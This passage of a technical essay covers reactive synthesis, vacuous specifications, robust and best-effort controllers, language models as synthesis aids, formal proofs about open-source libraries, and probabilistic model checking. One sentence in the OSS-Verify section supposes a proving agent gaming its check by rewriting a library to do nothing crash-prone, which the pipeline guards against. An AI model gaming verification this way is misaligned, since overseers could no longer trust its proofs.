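An implication is true when its first half is false. A controller can therefore meet □◇¬p → □◇g by going infinitely often, or by making sure that, from some point on, the lane never clears. In the game above, the controller has no influence on p. But if a person cannot leave the lane while the vehicle blocks the exit, the vehicle can stop across the exit when somebody is in the lane and stay there for ever, which meets the specification without delivering anything.

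*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this problem in controllers for robots. One of its checks tests whether the system can force the assumptions to fail. A standard way to test this is to replace the system's goals with one that nothing can satisfy. If the system still wins from some state it can reach, it must be winning by making the assumptions fail. Another check examines a finished controller for structural failures to make progress. Other researchers build the precaution into synthesis by accepting only strategies that always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions. All of these checks use the same kind of game, so the repair needs no new theory, but it does require recognising that the original specification was too generous.

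### How hard is it?

Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. The worst-case running time of even the best algorithm grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. For n = 5 the expression is about four billion, and for n = 6 it is about 10¹⁹. Most of this growth comes from building the automaton. Translating LTL into an automaton that may guess can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can do so again. Solving the resulting game takes comparatively little time. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) notes that parity games can be solved in time quasi-polynomial in the number of states and priorities, which is only slightly worse than polynomial.

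Roboticists mostly avoid the first step by restricting the formulas. The fragment they use is called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). It allows initial conditions, safety rules that relate one step to the next, and a single implication between things that recur:

(□◇J₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₖ)

Each J is a condition the environment should meet infinitely often, and each G is a goal of the system. The vehicle's specification has this form, with ¬p as the only J and g as the only G. An algorithm can solve such a game by computing three nested fixed points. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), the work is at most proportional to n³mk, where n now means the number of states in the game. The bound is polynomial in n, but the game has a state for every combination of the variables' values, so each further yes-or-no variable doubles n and multiplies the bound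 by eight. GR(1) synthesis therefore still takes exponential time in the number of variables.

The problem is harder with several controllers. Suppose two vehicles share the yard, each sees only its own surroundings, and a specification covers their joint behaviour. Each has to act on a guess about what the other has seen. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990, in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, that no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable controllers exist. Their proof makes the controllers spell out the run of an arbitrary computer program, so such an algorithm could also decide which programs halt, which is impossible. The problem remains solvable for some arrangements, including a single controller that sees everything.

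### Robots and tasks that end

A driverless car usually has a planner for local decisions, such as whether to stay in its lane or enter an intersection. Engineers tend to write this planner by hand as a finite-state machine. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that a naive version needs fewer than five states. After engineers patch the corner cases found in testing, it may consist of at least three interacting machines with more than twenty states each, and almost nobody can analyse it. Synthesis would instead generate the machine from the rules.

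Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed the best-known version for robots in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009). They divide the space into regions and represent the robot's sensors by propositions that the environment sets. A specification in a fragment of LTL describes the task, such as searching an area or avoiding collisions. The synthesised machine decides which region to enter next, and a separate motion controller for each pair of neighbouring regions steers the robot from one to the other. The robot can react to events during its mission, which a fixed plan does not allow. The guarantee holds only in "admissible" environments, which satisfy the written assumptions. With several robots, each treats the others as part of its environment. This avoids the undecidable joint problem but requires assumptions about how the other robots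 behave.

Many robot tasks end, so infinite traces are an awkward model for them. On a finite trace, □◇g means only that g is true at the last step, because "then or later" can only mean "now" at that point. LTL with finite traces, LTLf, suits requirements such as "deliver the package and return to the bay without hitting anyone". An ordinary finite automaton can recognise the traces that satisfy an LTLf formula, and the system wins by forcing the automaton into an accepting state. Computing a winning strategy takes one reachability fixed point and no parity condition. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but the constructions are simpler. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) extends this advantage to endless tasks by translating LTL into LTLf+, a logic for specifying which finite prefixes of an infinite run must satisfy an LTLf formula. Finite-trace tasks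 still need assumptions about the environment, because a person who never leaves the lane prevents even a single delivery.

### How far do the tools reach?

The worst case is a poor guide to how hard synthesis is for the specifications that engineers write. The annual SYNTCOMP competition runs synthesis programs on a common collection of specifications. In 2025 the LTL track had 1,586 of them. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and SemML solved 1,295, about 82 per cent each.

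Křetínský and colleagues have since rebuilt SemML and run it on the same collection themselves, with a limit of 30 minutes for each specification. The new version decided realizability in 1,412 of 1,585 cases and produced a Mealy machine in 1,391. The best of the other programs in their comparison produced 1,314. SemML builds the automaton piece by piece, tries to solve the game on the part it has, and uses machine learning to choose which part to build next. A bad choice slows the program but does not affect correctness, because the program accepts only a strategy that wins. All the programs solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and none solved 128 of them, so only a few hundred cases separate good programs from mediocre ones. Most of the specifications also describe hardware and abstract protocols, so a high total is little evidence of how a program would perform on the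 yard.

Numbers are a further obstacle. The algorithms above need finitely many states, and a battery level or a distance has no natural limit. Suppose the vehicle is x metres from its bay and can always come one metre closer. The calculation finds first that it can reach the bay from 0, then from 0 and 1, then from 0, 1 and 2, and it never stops. The answer, that every x is winning, is obvious to a person who sees the pattern. Researchers have worked on two ways round this:

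- Acceleration, the subject of *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (2026), jumps to the limit of such a sequence by proving that some quantity keeps falling.
- Abstraction refinement replaces the numbers with a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the battery is above 20 per cent", and solves the resulting finite game. If the environment wins, the program checks whether its counter-strategy works with the real numbers. If it does not, the program adds a statement that rules it out and tries again.

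*Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2025) extended this line of work to all of LTL. Its tool, sweap, handles systems with unbounded integers, and Di Stefano (2026) describes it as a refinement loop that uses existing finite-state programs, including SemML, as black boxes. The general problem is undecidable, so no such method can succeed on every specification, but the extension shows that the theory does not depend on a finite number of states. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) supports the same conclusion using logic, by generalising Church's problem to infinite-state systems and solving it in some important cases.

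### Language models as synthesis aids

Another approach to the worst case is to have a large language model guess a controller and then check it. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable SYNTCOMP specifications and tested the results with a model checker. GPT-5 solved 229. The conventional program ltlsynt produced solutions for 396, taking 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 107 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved only 150 when asked for the controllers in a lower-level circuit format.

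*Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and let them reason for longer. The model writes either a circuit that meets the specification or an environment strategy that proves it unrealizable. A model checker then checks the answer and, if it is wrong, returns a counterexample to the model. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 and then 1,355. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 123.

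The paper's main comparison is between GPT-5.5 and the 2025 competition winner, and GPT-5.5 solved 170 more problems. Its lead over the rebuilt SemML is about 76, and those two ran on different hardware under different limits. The paper also counts GPT-5's 229 solutions out of all 1,586 problems, although Egolf and colleagues tried it on only 433, so the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 looks larger than it was. Still, the language-model method was far behind the conventional programs in one experiment and level with them or ahead in another published two months later.

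A circuit that passes the model checker is correct for every input sequence, however the language model produced it. If the language model finds no circuit, one may still exist, whereas a conventional program that finishes settles the question. Checking can also become the bottleneck. In the experiment by Egolf and colleagues, 41 of GPT-5's answers timed out in the model checker, then timed out again when rerun with a fresh ten-minute limit.

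Schmitt and colleagues also tried parameterized synthesis, which bears directly on open environments because it looks for one design that works for any number of participants. A normal specification fixes that number. For example, one of theirs describes a detector that reports when all of 27 clients have finished. No algorithm can solve parameterized synthesis in general. GPT-5.5 found designs that passed the model checker for about 36 of 57 parameterized specifications, but the checker could test them only for particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition. Nobody has proved that the designs work for all larger numbers.

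The last experiment gave Gemini English descriptions of the same 57 systems at the largest size. Its circuits met the hand-written formal specification in about 32 cases, and in 30 when it first translated the English into a formula. Conventional programs, which need the formula, solved 19.

### What the game presupposes

A synthesis game leaves the timing and order of events open. The engineer writes no model of how people behave beyond the assumptions, and the controller must handle every sequence of events that the assumptions allow. This partly answers critics who say that existing theory needs the environment described in advance.

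A negative answer is even more general, because if a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a counter-strategy that defeats every controller, whether hand-written, synthesised or trained on any amount of data. A more intelligent agent still cannot make a delivery if a person blocks its way and will not move. Its designers can weaken the requirement, justify a stronger assumption about the environment, or give the agent more information or more ways to act.

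To achieve this generality, the game treats the environment as an opponent. But people in a yard are not trying to stop deliveries, and most of them step aside when a vehicle waits. The game cannot express "most" or "usually", so the engineer has to turn this courtesy into a strict assumption such as □◇¬p, and needs some other reason to believe it. If a person breaks the assumption, the implication is still true, but the owner gets no deliveries. Using probabilities to describe how people behave is one way to avoid treating them as opponents.

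The other conditions from model checking remain. The specification is fixed before play begins, and the vehicle is assumed to read p correctly. Some games let the system see only part of the state, but they are harder to solve and still need a description of what the sensors can miss. Above all, the engineer has to name the environment's variables before anyone can determine who wins. Infinite-state synthesis lets a variable take any value, and parameterized synthesis lets the number of people vary, but neither accounts for a new kind of object, such as the loose cable.

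## What is left of a guarantee when the environment breaks its assumptions?

Take again the delivery vehicle that must commit to going or staying before it learns who will be in the lane, and so can be safe only by never moving. Suppose cameras at a marked crossing now show one step ahead whether anyone is about to use it. The rest of the lane has no such cameras, so the vehicle still cannot safely go. To get deliveries, the engineer assumes that people enter the lane only at the crossing. If *stray* is true whenever someone is in the lane elsewhere, the safety part of the specification becomes

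□¬*stray* → □¬*hit*

The flaw is in the implication. Once a single person steps out elsewhere, its first half is false for the whole run, so the implication is true whatever the vehicle does. The vehicle could hit that person, and everyone who uses the marked crossing the following week, and still satisfy the specification. Logicians call such an implication vacuously true. A synthesis program that looks for a small controller may even favor one that ignores *stray*, because reacting to it takes extra logic.

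In the simpler game with p and g, the engineer avoided this by keeping the safety rule outside the implication. That works only for rules the vehicle can obey whatever the environment does.

### Guarantees that degrade

Three example controllers all give way at the crossing as long as nobody strays. For simplicity, *hit* is true at every step where the vehicle goes while someone is in the lane.

- The blind controller pays no attention to people elsewhere in the lane.
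- The careful controller goes only if the lane was empty in the previous step.
- The reckless controller behaves like the blind one until somebody strays, and from then on it goes in every step, even when the crossing is in use.

All three satisfy the implication. To exclude the reckless controller, the engineer can add a requirement to recover:

◇□¬*stray* → ◇□¬*hit*

If people eventually stop straying, the vehicle must eventually stop hitting people. The blind controller still meets this requirement. If someone steps out and stands still for ten time steps, it drives at them ten times, but the hits end when the person leaves.

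*Synthesizing Robust Systems* (Bloem, Greimel, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2009) gives a stricter criterion, which compares the number of violations by the system with the number by the environment. A system is k-robust if there is a constant d such that, in every run, the system's violations number at most k times the environment's, plus d. Suppose each new entry away from the crossing counts as one violation by the environment. The careful controller can hit someone only in the step in which they enter, so it is 1-robust with d = 0. The blind controller is not k-robust for any k, because one entry can lead to any number of violations by the system if the person stays in the lane.

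| Controller | Implication | Recovery | At most one hit per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | met | met | met |
| Blind | met | met | violated |
| Reckless | met | violated | violated |

The result depends on how the engineer counts violations. If every step with a person in the wrong place counted as a new violation by the environment, the blind controller would also be 1-robust. An owner may also find one collision per surprise intolerable, in which case the vehicle has to drive more slowly or the yard needs more cameras.

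Bloem, Ehlers, Jacobs and Könighofer compared the known remedies against four goals in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). A controller should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and do as well as it can when they fail. If it cannot meet the guarantees against every environment, it should still meet them when the environment allows it. It should also help the environment keep the assumptions, so it must not stop the lane from ever clearing by blocking the exit. They concluded that each method they reviewed fell short of at least one goal.

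### Doing one's best

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin took up the third goal in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), comparing strategies by the environments in which each succeeds. One strategy dominates another if it reaches the goal in every environment where the other does, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds in some environment where the other fails. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy strictly dominates it.

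Suppose again that the vehicle sees the lane before it moves, and that its goal is to deliver one package without hitting anyone. Since a person may never leave the lane, the goal is unrealizable and ordinary synthesis returns no controller. Some strategies are still better than others. A vehicle that waits ten steps and then gives up strictly dominates one that never leaves its bay, and a vehicle that waits as long as necessary strictly dominates both. As *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) points out, a best-effort strategy always exists, so there is no need to check whether there is one. If the goal can be enforced, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones.

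One way to compute such a strategy is to solve two games, the usual one and one in which the environment cooperates. In the cooperative game, it is enough that some p and some g lead towards the goal. The agent plays a winning strategy from any state where it has one, and otherwise follows a path on which a cooperative environment would let it succeed. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), the problem is complete for doubly exponential time in the size of the goal, so in the worst case it is no harder than ordinary synthesis.

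The definition leaves many choices open. Suppose the vehicle must commit to the front road or the back road, and either may be blocked. Each choice succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so neither dominates and both are best-effort. This remains true even if one road is almost always blocked, because the definition depends only on which environments are possible, not on how likely they are.

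The guarantee also becomes vacuous once the goal is lost. If the vehicle has hit someone, no continuation can satisfy "deliver without hitting anyone", so a best-effort strategy may take any action that the rules for actions permit, even one that hits a second person. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), a strategy is legal only if it always respects the preconditions of its actions. If an engineer makes "nobody visible in the lane" a precondition of going, instead of part of the goal, that rule still applies after the goal is lost. Arranging goals in tiers also helps, since the agent can still pursue the easier ones when a harder one is out of reach.

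The second place is the assumption itself. Dominance compares strategies only against environments that satisfy the stated assumptions, so under □¬*stray* the blind controller does as well as the careful one. Aminof, De Giacomo, Lomuscio, Murano and Rubin addressed this in *Synthesizing Strategies Under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors* (2020). The engineer writes two descriptions of the environment, one for expected behaviour and a broader one that includes the exceptions. The agent must enforce its goal under the first and make a best effort under the second. They proved that the two demands never conflict. If the second description includes straying people, the careful controller strictly dominates the blind one, because it waits for a person whom the blind one would hit.

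### Deriving and watching the assumption

All these methods start from an assumption that somebody wrote down. In *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019), Sanjit Seshia proposed that a program derive the assumption instead by analysing the system. The assumption must be strong enough for the guarantee to follow, and a runtime monitor, a program that checks a condition while the system operates, must be able to check it efficiently.

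The aim is to find the weakest sufficient assumption, the one that the most environments satisfy. The assumption has to be about what the environment does, because otherwise the weakest assumption under which the vehicle hits nobody is that the vehicle hits nobody. For a safety rule, a program can mark the states in which a collision has become unavoidable and assume that the environment never makes a move that leads to one.

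For the vehicle, those states depend on its stopping distance. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle's stopping distance d is 3.75 metres at 3 metres per second and 0.75 metres at 1 metre per second. The derived assumption is that nobody enters the lane closer than d in front of the vehicle. It no longer matters where people cross, and the vehicle can rely on a weaker assumption by slowing down. Topcu and colleagues want an assurance argument to include how sensitive it is to shifts in its context, which here can be given in metres.

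But a monitor that detects violations of this assumption raises the alarm too late, because the vehicle cannot stop in time once someone has entered the lane closer than d. The monitor has to detect something earlier, such as a person walking towards the lane, and slow the vehicle down while there is still room to stop. A useful monitored condition is therefore stricter than the weakest assumption, so it produces false alarms when people approach the lane and then stop at the edge.

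A liveness assumption, such as "the lane is clear infinitely often", needs a deadline before a monitor can check it. The monitor also depends on the same cameras as the vehicle, so a person hidden behind a parked lorry violates the assumption without triggering an alarm.

### Environments with goals of their own

People and other machines in the yard have aims. A theory can use this by describing what groups of agents are able to bring about, or by predicting what they will do.

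Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in full in 2002, does the former. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that ensure φ whatever everyone else does. Thus ⟨⟨*vehicle*⟩⟩□¬*hit* means that the vehicle can avoid collisions unaided. The formula ⟨⟨*vehicle, forklift*⟩⟩◇*deliver* means that the vehicle and a forklift truck can together bring about a delivery. ATL can also express the owner's requirement that the vehicle never lose the ability to deliver:

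⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□⟨⟨*vehicle*⟩⟩◇*deliver*

Here ∅ is the empty group, so the first part means "always, whatever anyone does". The vehicle fails, as it did in module checking, because a person who never moves can stop it.

If every agent sees the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. In a yard, each agent sees only its own surroundings. Dima and Ţiplea proved in 2011 that when agents have partial views and can remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can check every ATL formula. The obstacle resembles the one Pnueli and Rosner found for joint controllers. The problem becomes decidable again if each agent's move depends only on what it sees at that moment, since there are then finitely many strategies. But an agent with no memory may be unable to do things a real vehicle does easily, such as remembering that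 someone just walked behind a lorry.

Rational synthesis, which Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced in 2010, uses the goals of the agents in the environment to predict their behavior. Each agent has its own specification. The system's strategy has to work when the others are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the original, cooperative version, the algorithm also proposes strategies to the others, who follow them because they have no reason to deviate. Later work by Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi requires the system to succeed in every equilibrium.

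Suppose the only other user of the lane is a forklift whose driver must leave the lane again and again to reach the loading dock. Against a worst-case opponent, delivery is unrealizable, because the forklift could park in the lane forever. But then the driver would never reach the dock. If the vehicle always gives way, the driver can reach the dock whenever they like, so in every equilibrium they do so infinitely often. The lane is then clear infinitely often, and the vehicle delivers. The engineer no longer has to assume □◇¬p, since it follows from the driver's goal.

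The engineer does have to know that goal and rely on the driver to pursue it competently. If the driver falls asleep in the lane, the guarantee fails as completely as it did when the pedestrian strayed.

The set of agents may also change during a run. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Kouvaros, Lomuscio, Pirovano and Punchihewa studied systems that any number of agents may join and leave as they run. They proved that verification is undecidable in general, but identified one class of systems for which it is decidable and gave a partial procedure for another. Progress is possible because the agents follow a known pattern of behaviour, so a newcomer may arrive at any time but must be of a known type. If the agents are interchangeable, a checker can often ignore their identities and record only which local states are occupied. Twenty people in fifty places gave about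 10³⁴ arrangements, but there are only 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sets of occupied places, and these cover every possible number of people. However, the checker can no longer distinguish one person in a doorway from five.

### Proofs about libraries and their unknown callers

A software library also has an open environment, since nobody can list the programs that will call it. OSS-Verify, a project published in October 2026, shows how much a proof can depend on an unstated assumption about those callers. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude, Anthropic's language model, prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results as a defence against AI systems that easily find and exploit bugs.

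OSS-Verify took the specification for each library from existing fuzz harnesses. These are small programs that pass inputs to a library for fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem. The pipeline compiles the library and harness into a single program, adding checks that turn invalid memory access into a crash. The theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, whatever responses the modelled operating system gives. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq, an independent proof checker, accepts or rejects it. If the agent finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. An agent could make the theorem trivial to prove by rewriting the library to do nothing that could crash, so the pipeline penalises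 changes and logs them for audit.

The agents produced proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a harness starts, and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines. For comparison, the seL4 kernel took about twenty person-years to verify by hand. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, mentions an image-decoder bug that took an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory to trigger. According to the same report, Anthropic stresses that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof.

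Lim and colleagues use a small constructed library to show how a proof can miss a bug because of one of those assumptions. One function opens a stream of data, another reads the next piece and advances a position marker, and a third closes the stream. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total length. The harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. The marker is at zero on the first read, so the bytes that remain equal the total and the mistake has no effect. The theorem is therefore true for every input, and the proof succeeds.

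Now a client opens a 64-byte stream and makes two 40-byte reads, which the library's rules allow. The second read starts at position 40. The function does not shorten it, because 40 is less than the total of 64, so the read runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. Attackers can use such out-of-bounds reads to obtain memory contents that the program should not reveal. The proof is still correct, because its theorem covers only clients that read once.

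The remedy in *Pre-QED* is to weaken the assumption until it covers every legal client. A verification harness treats its input as a list of instructions to open, read or close, and skips any that would break the library's rules. A language-model agent extracts these rules from the code and documentation. It writes those about the order of calls in LTL. Part of one rule is that nothing is read before the first opening:

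(¬*read* U *open*) ∨ □¬*read*

This has the same form as the rule that an agent may delete only what it has shown it owns. A proof attempt for the new harness fails on the faulty library, which exposes the bug.

Lim and colleagues built such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the old harnesses used 22.1 per cent of a library's functions and the new ones 89.3 per cent. These percentages count the functions a harness calls, regardless of order, so a harness could reach 100 per cent and still test only one sequence. Lim and colleagues report that fuzzing with the new harnesses found more bugs, but they do not say how many. They left out two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness of that size.

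They have not proved the new theorems, which they released as challenges for others. A proof about one read can follow the program step by step, but a proof about any number of reads needs an invariant, a statement that stays true after every call, such as "the marker never passes the end of the stream". Finding invariants for real libraries in compiled code is much harder. The guarantee would still depend on the client obeying the rules, and on the agent and its reviewers having understood them.

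Other assumptions concern the system a program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a compression program that had been proved correct with the Lean proof assistant. Fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the verified program relied on. OSS-Verify works on compiled code, so its proofs include the supporting code compiled into each program. But they cover only single-threaded programs, and they still rely on models of the processor and operating system and on the proof checker.

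### Events without a symbol

A software library has a fixed list of functions, so a caller can surprise its designers only by the order and content of its calls, but no fixed list covers what can happen in the yard. Suppose a loose cable catches on the vehicle's axle. No variable in the model represents cables, so no stated assumption has failed and the count of the environment's violations stays at zero. A monitor that watches for straying people detects nothing. Best-effort synthesis does not help, because it compares strategies only against environments described in the existing variables. Verification of open multi-agent systems does not help either, because it allows any number of newcomers but requires knowing how each type behaves.

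A monitor can still detect the cable's effects. If the controller has ordered the vehicle to go and the wheels do not turn, the monitor can detect a violation of the assumption that the vehicle moves when told to, even if nobody thought of cables. Control engineers similarly design for any disturbance up to a certain size, whatever its cause. A specification can therefore cover an unforeseen event that changes something the vehicle measures, provided the change is small enough or the alarm comes early enough.

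This partly meets Topcu and colleagues' suggestion that autonomous systems be required to take corrective action after unforeseen changes that endanger safety. It does nothing for the worker whose contact lens lies in the vehicle's path, because crushing the lens changes no quantity that the vehicle measures. Existing theory can distinguish a vehicle that crushes the lens from one that does not, since an engineer who had thought of the lens could add a proposition for it in ordinary LTL. But the engineer would have to write the requirement before anyone had thought of lenses, and none of the repairs provides a way to do that.

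## What can be guaranteed when the environment is random and its probabilities uncertain?

An engineer who knows how often people use the lane, or how often the sensors miss someone, cannot use that knowledge in a synthesis game.

Suppose the delivery vehicle crosses the lane 1,000 times in a season, and a person is in the lane at a tenth of the crossings. The sensors miss a person with probability 0.01 when the vehicle drives fast and 0.001 when it drives slowly, and the vehicle hits anyone the sensors miss. If the crossings are modeled as a game, a person may be there and the sensors may fail at every crossing. The requirement □¬*hit* is therefore unrealizable at either speed, and it gives a synthesis program no basis for choosing the slower one.

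The fast vehicle and the slow one have the same set of possible traces, since each could hit someone at any crossing or never hit anyone. No LTL formula or hyperproperty can therefore distinguish them. But the chance of at least one collision in the season is 63 per cent for the fast vehicle and 9.5 per cent for the slow one, so an owner who will accept at most a 10 per cent chance can accept only the slow one.

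Distinguishing the two vehicles requires a new mathematical object, a probability measure over traces. Probability therefore passes the test for a new foundation, but it is not a recent one. In the 1980s, researchers developed algorithms to compute the probability that a program satisfies an LTL formula, mainly to verify randomized algorithms (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*).

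### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain is a transition system in which the probability distribution over the next state depends only on the present state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the distribution also depends on an action chosen by an agent. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, s̄, A, δ, AP, L). S, A, AP and L are the states, actions, propositions and labels, as in a labelled transition system, and s̄ is the initial state. The function δ gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action.

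A model of the crossing problem needs only two states, *running* and *collided*. Each step is one crossing, and in the *running* state the vehicle chooses *fast* or *slow*. The chance of a collision at one crossing is the chance that a person is there times the chance that the sensors miss them.

| Action | Collision at one crossing | At least one collision in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *fast* | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% |
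| *slow* | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% |

Once a strategy, or policy, is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state. The vehicle can also mix speeds, but a fixed schedule can include at most five fast crossings if the risk is to stay within 10 per cent.

### Stating the bound in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, replaces the quantifiers ∀ and ∃ of the branching-time logic CTL with a bound on probability. The owner's limit is

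P≤0.1 [◇≤¹⁰⁰⁰ *hit*]

and it reads "the probability of a hit within 1,000 steps is at most 0.1". On an MDP, the formula is true only if every strategy keeps to the bound. The vehicle's MDP violates it, because one strategy is always to drive fast. To find out whether some strategy keeps to the bound, the engineer asks for the minimum probability over all strategies. It is 9.5 per cent, so a suitable strategy exists.

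Bounds can also be nested. The formula P≥1 [□ P≥0.9 [◇≤²⁰ *deliver*]] requires that at every step the vehicle be at least 90 per cent likely to deliver within the next 20 steps. This adds a probability and a deadline to the owner's earlier wish that the vehicle never lose the ability to deliver.

Adding probabilities also changes whether the vehicle satisfies □◇*deliver*. In the five-state model, the requirement failed because a person might step into the path and stay forever. Suppose instead that someone blocks the path on a tenth of the trips and leaves with probability 0.3 at each time step. The chance that they are still there after n time steps is 0.7ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. The vehicle then delivers infinitely often with probability 1, without any assumption such as □◇¬*blocked*. This would still be true if the probability of leaving were 0.001 instead of 0.3. The guarantee could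 fail if the obstacle were a lorry whose driver had gone home, because its chance of leaving would fall over time.

### Computing the minimum and maximum

Tools usually compute these probabilities by value iteration. Each state s has a value V(s), which starts at 1 in the target state and 0 everywhere else. In each round, the program replaces the value of every other state by

V(s) ← min over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)

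where the sum runs over all next states s′. The program looks one step ahead under each action a, averages the values it finds there, and keeps the smallest average. For the vehicle in *running*, the first round gives 0.0001, the chance of a collision at one slow crossing. The second gives 0.00019999, and round 1,000 gives 0.095. After k rounds the value is the minimum probability of a collision within k crossings, and the actions that produced the smallest averages form the strategy. With "max" in place of "min", the program finds the worst strategy and 0.63.

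This is the fixed-point calculation of reactive synthesis, except that it assigns each state a probability of reaching the target instead of placing it inside or outside the winning set.

If the formula has no deadline, the rounds continue until the values settle. For ◇*hit* they approach 1 even if the vehicle always drives slowly, because a vehicle that keeps crossing forever will almost surely hit someone. So with imperfect sensors, a bound on collision risk is meaningful only over a limited period. In this example, a program that stopped as soon as a round changed the value by less than 0.001 would stop after one round and report 0.0001, when the correct answer is 1. Newer variants of the algorithm avoid such errors, for example by computing a second sequence that approaches the answer from above.

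Any other LTL formula needs an automaton to track progress, and the automaton must again be deterministic. The checker runs it in step with the MDP and looks for end components, which are sets of states where some strategy can keep the run forever. It marks those in which the formula holds, then computes the probability of reaching one. This takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as in synthesis, but only polynomial in the size of the MDP.

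PRISM and Storm are the best-known programs that do all this. An engineer describes the system by its variables and by commands that change them with given probabilities. The program builds the model, computes the probability or the expected time or energy, and can return the strategy that achieves it. It can also compute trade-offs, such as how much more battery a higher chance of success requires. The programs can handle very large models when the models have a regular structure. A study of the Bluetooth protocol analysed Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states.

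### A robot in an office

The 2021 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrates MDPs with a map of an office building that Bruno Lacerda, David Parker and Nick Hawes made for a mobile robot. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes how that work developed in STRANDS, a project that ran robots in offices and care homes for long periods.

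The robot's map is a graph whose nodes are places, such as a kitchen or a desk, and whose edges are the routes between them. While it works, the robot records whether it got through each edge and how long it took. A statistical model uses these records to estimate the probability of arriving and the expected time for a given time of day. The robot must check whether a door is open before following an edge that leads through it. An attempt to follow an edge can also end in a situation from which the robot cannot recover, an outcome called ⊥.

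The tasks are LTL formulas that a finite run can fulfil, such as "visit these six offices and make a security check in each". One locked door can make the whole task impossible. Planning methods that minimise expected time usually assume that some strategy succeeds with probability 1. Lacerda and colleagues dropped this assumption because their robots often met closed doors. They wanted the robot to check as many offices as it could when it could not visit all six.

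Their planner therefore has three aims, in order of priority: to maximise the probability of completing the task, to maximise progress if completion is impossible, and to minimise the expected time. Either of the lower aims would be dangerous alone. A robot that only minimised time might make the task impossible at once because that was the quickest way to finish, and one that only maximised progress might choose to come close to completing the task over a strategy with some chance of completing it. During value iteration, the algorithm keeps a separate table of values for each aim and uses a lower-priority table only to break ties in a higher one.

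The finished strategy and the MDP together form a Markov chain. From this chain, the planner computes the expected time for successful runs and for failed runs, and the probability that the robot ends up in each place, so that a scheduler can plan the next task.

Robots ran with this model for a combined total of more than eight months, so the method is fast enough to plan on a working robot. But we can't tell from operating time alone whether the robots succeeded as often as the model predicted. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a real trial with underwater vehicles that collect data from seabed sensors. Strategies computed by probabilistic model checking outperformed the hand-designed ones already in use.

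### When the probabilities are uncertain

The guarantee for the slow vehicle depends on the 0.1 probability that there are people in the lane. If the engineer knows only that this probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the risk over 1,000 slow crossings is between 4.9 and 18 per cent, so the owner's limit of 10 per cent is no longer guaranteed. No mixture of speeds can restore the guarantee, because driving slowly was already the safest choice. The vehicle could still stay within the limit by making no more than 526 crossings.

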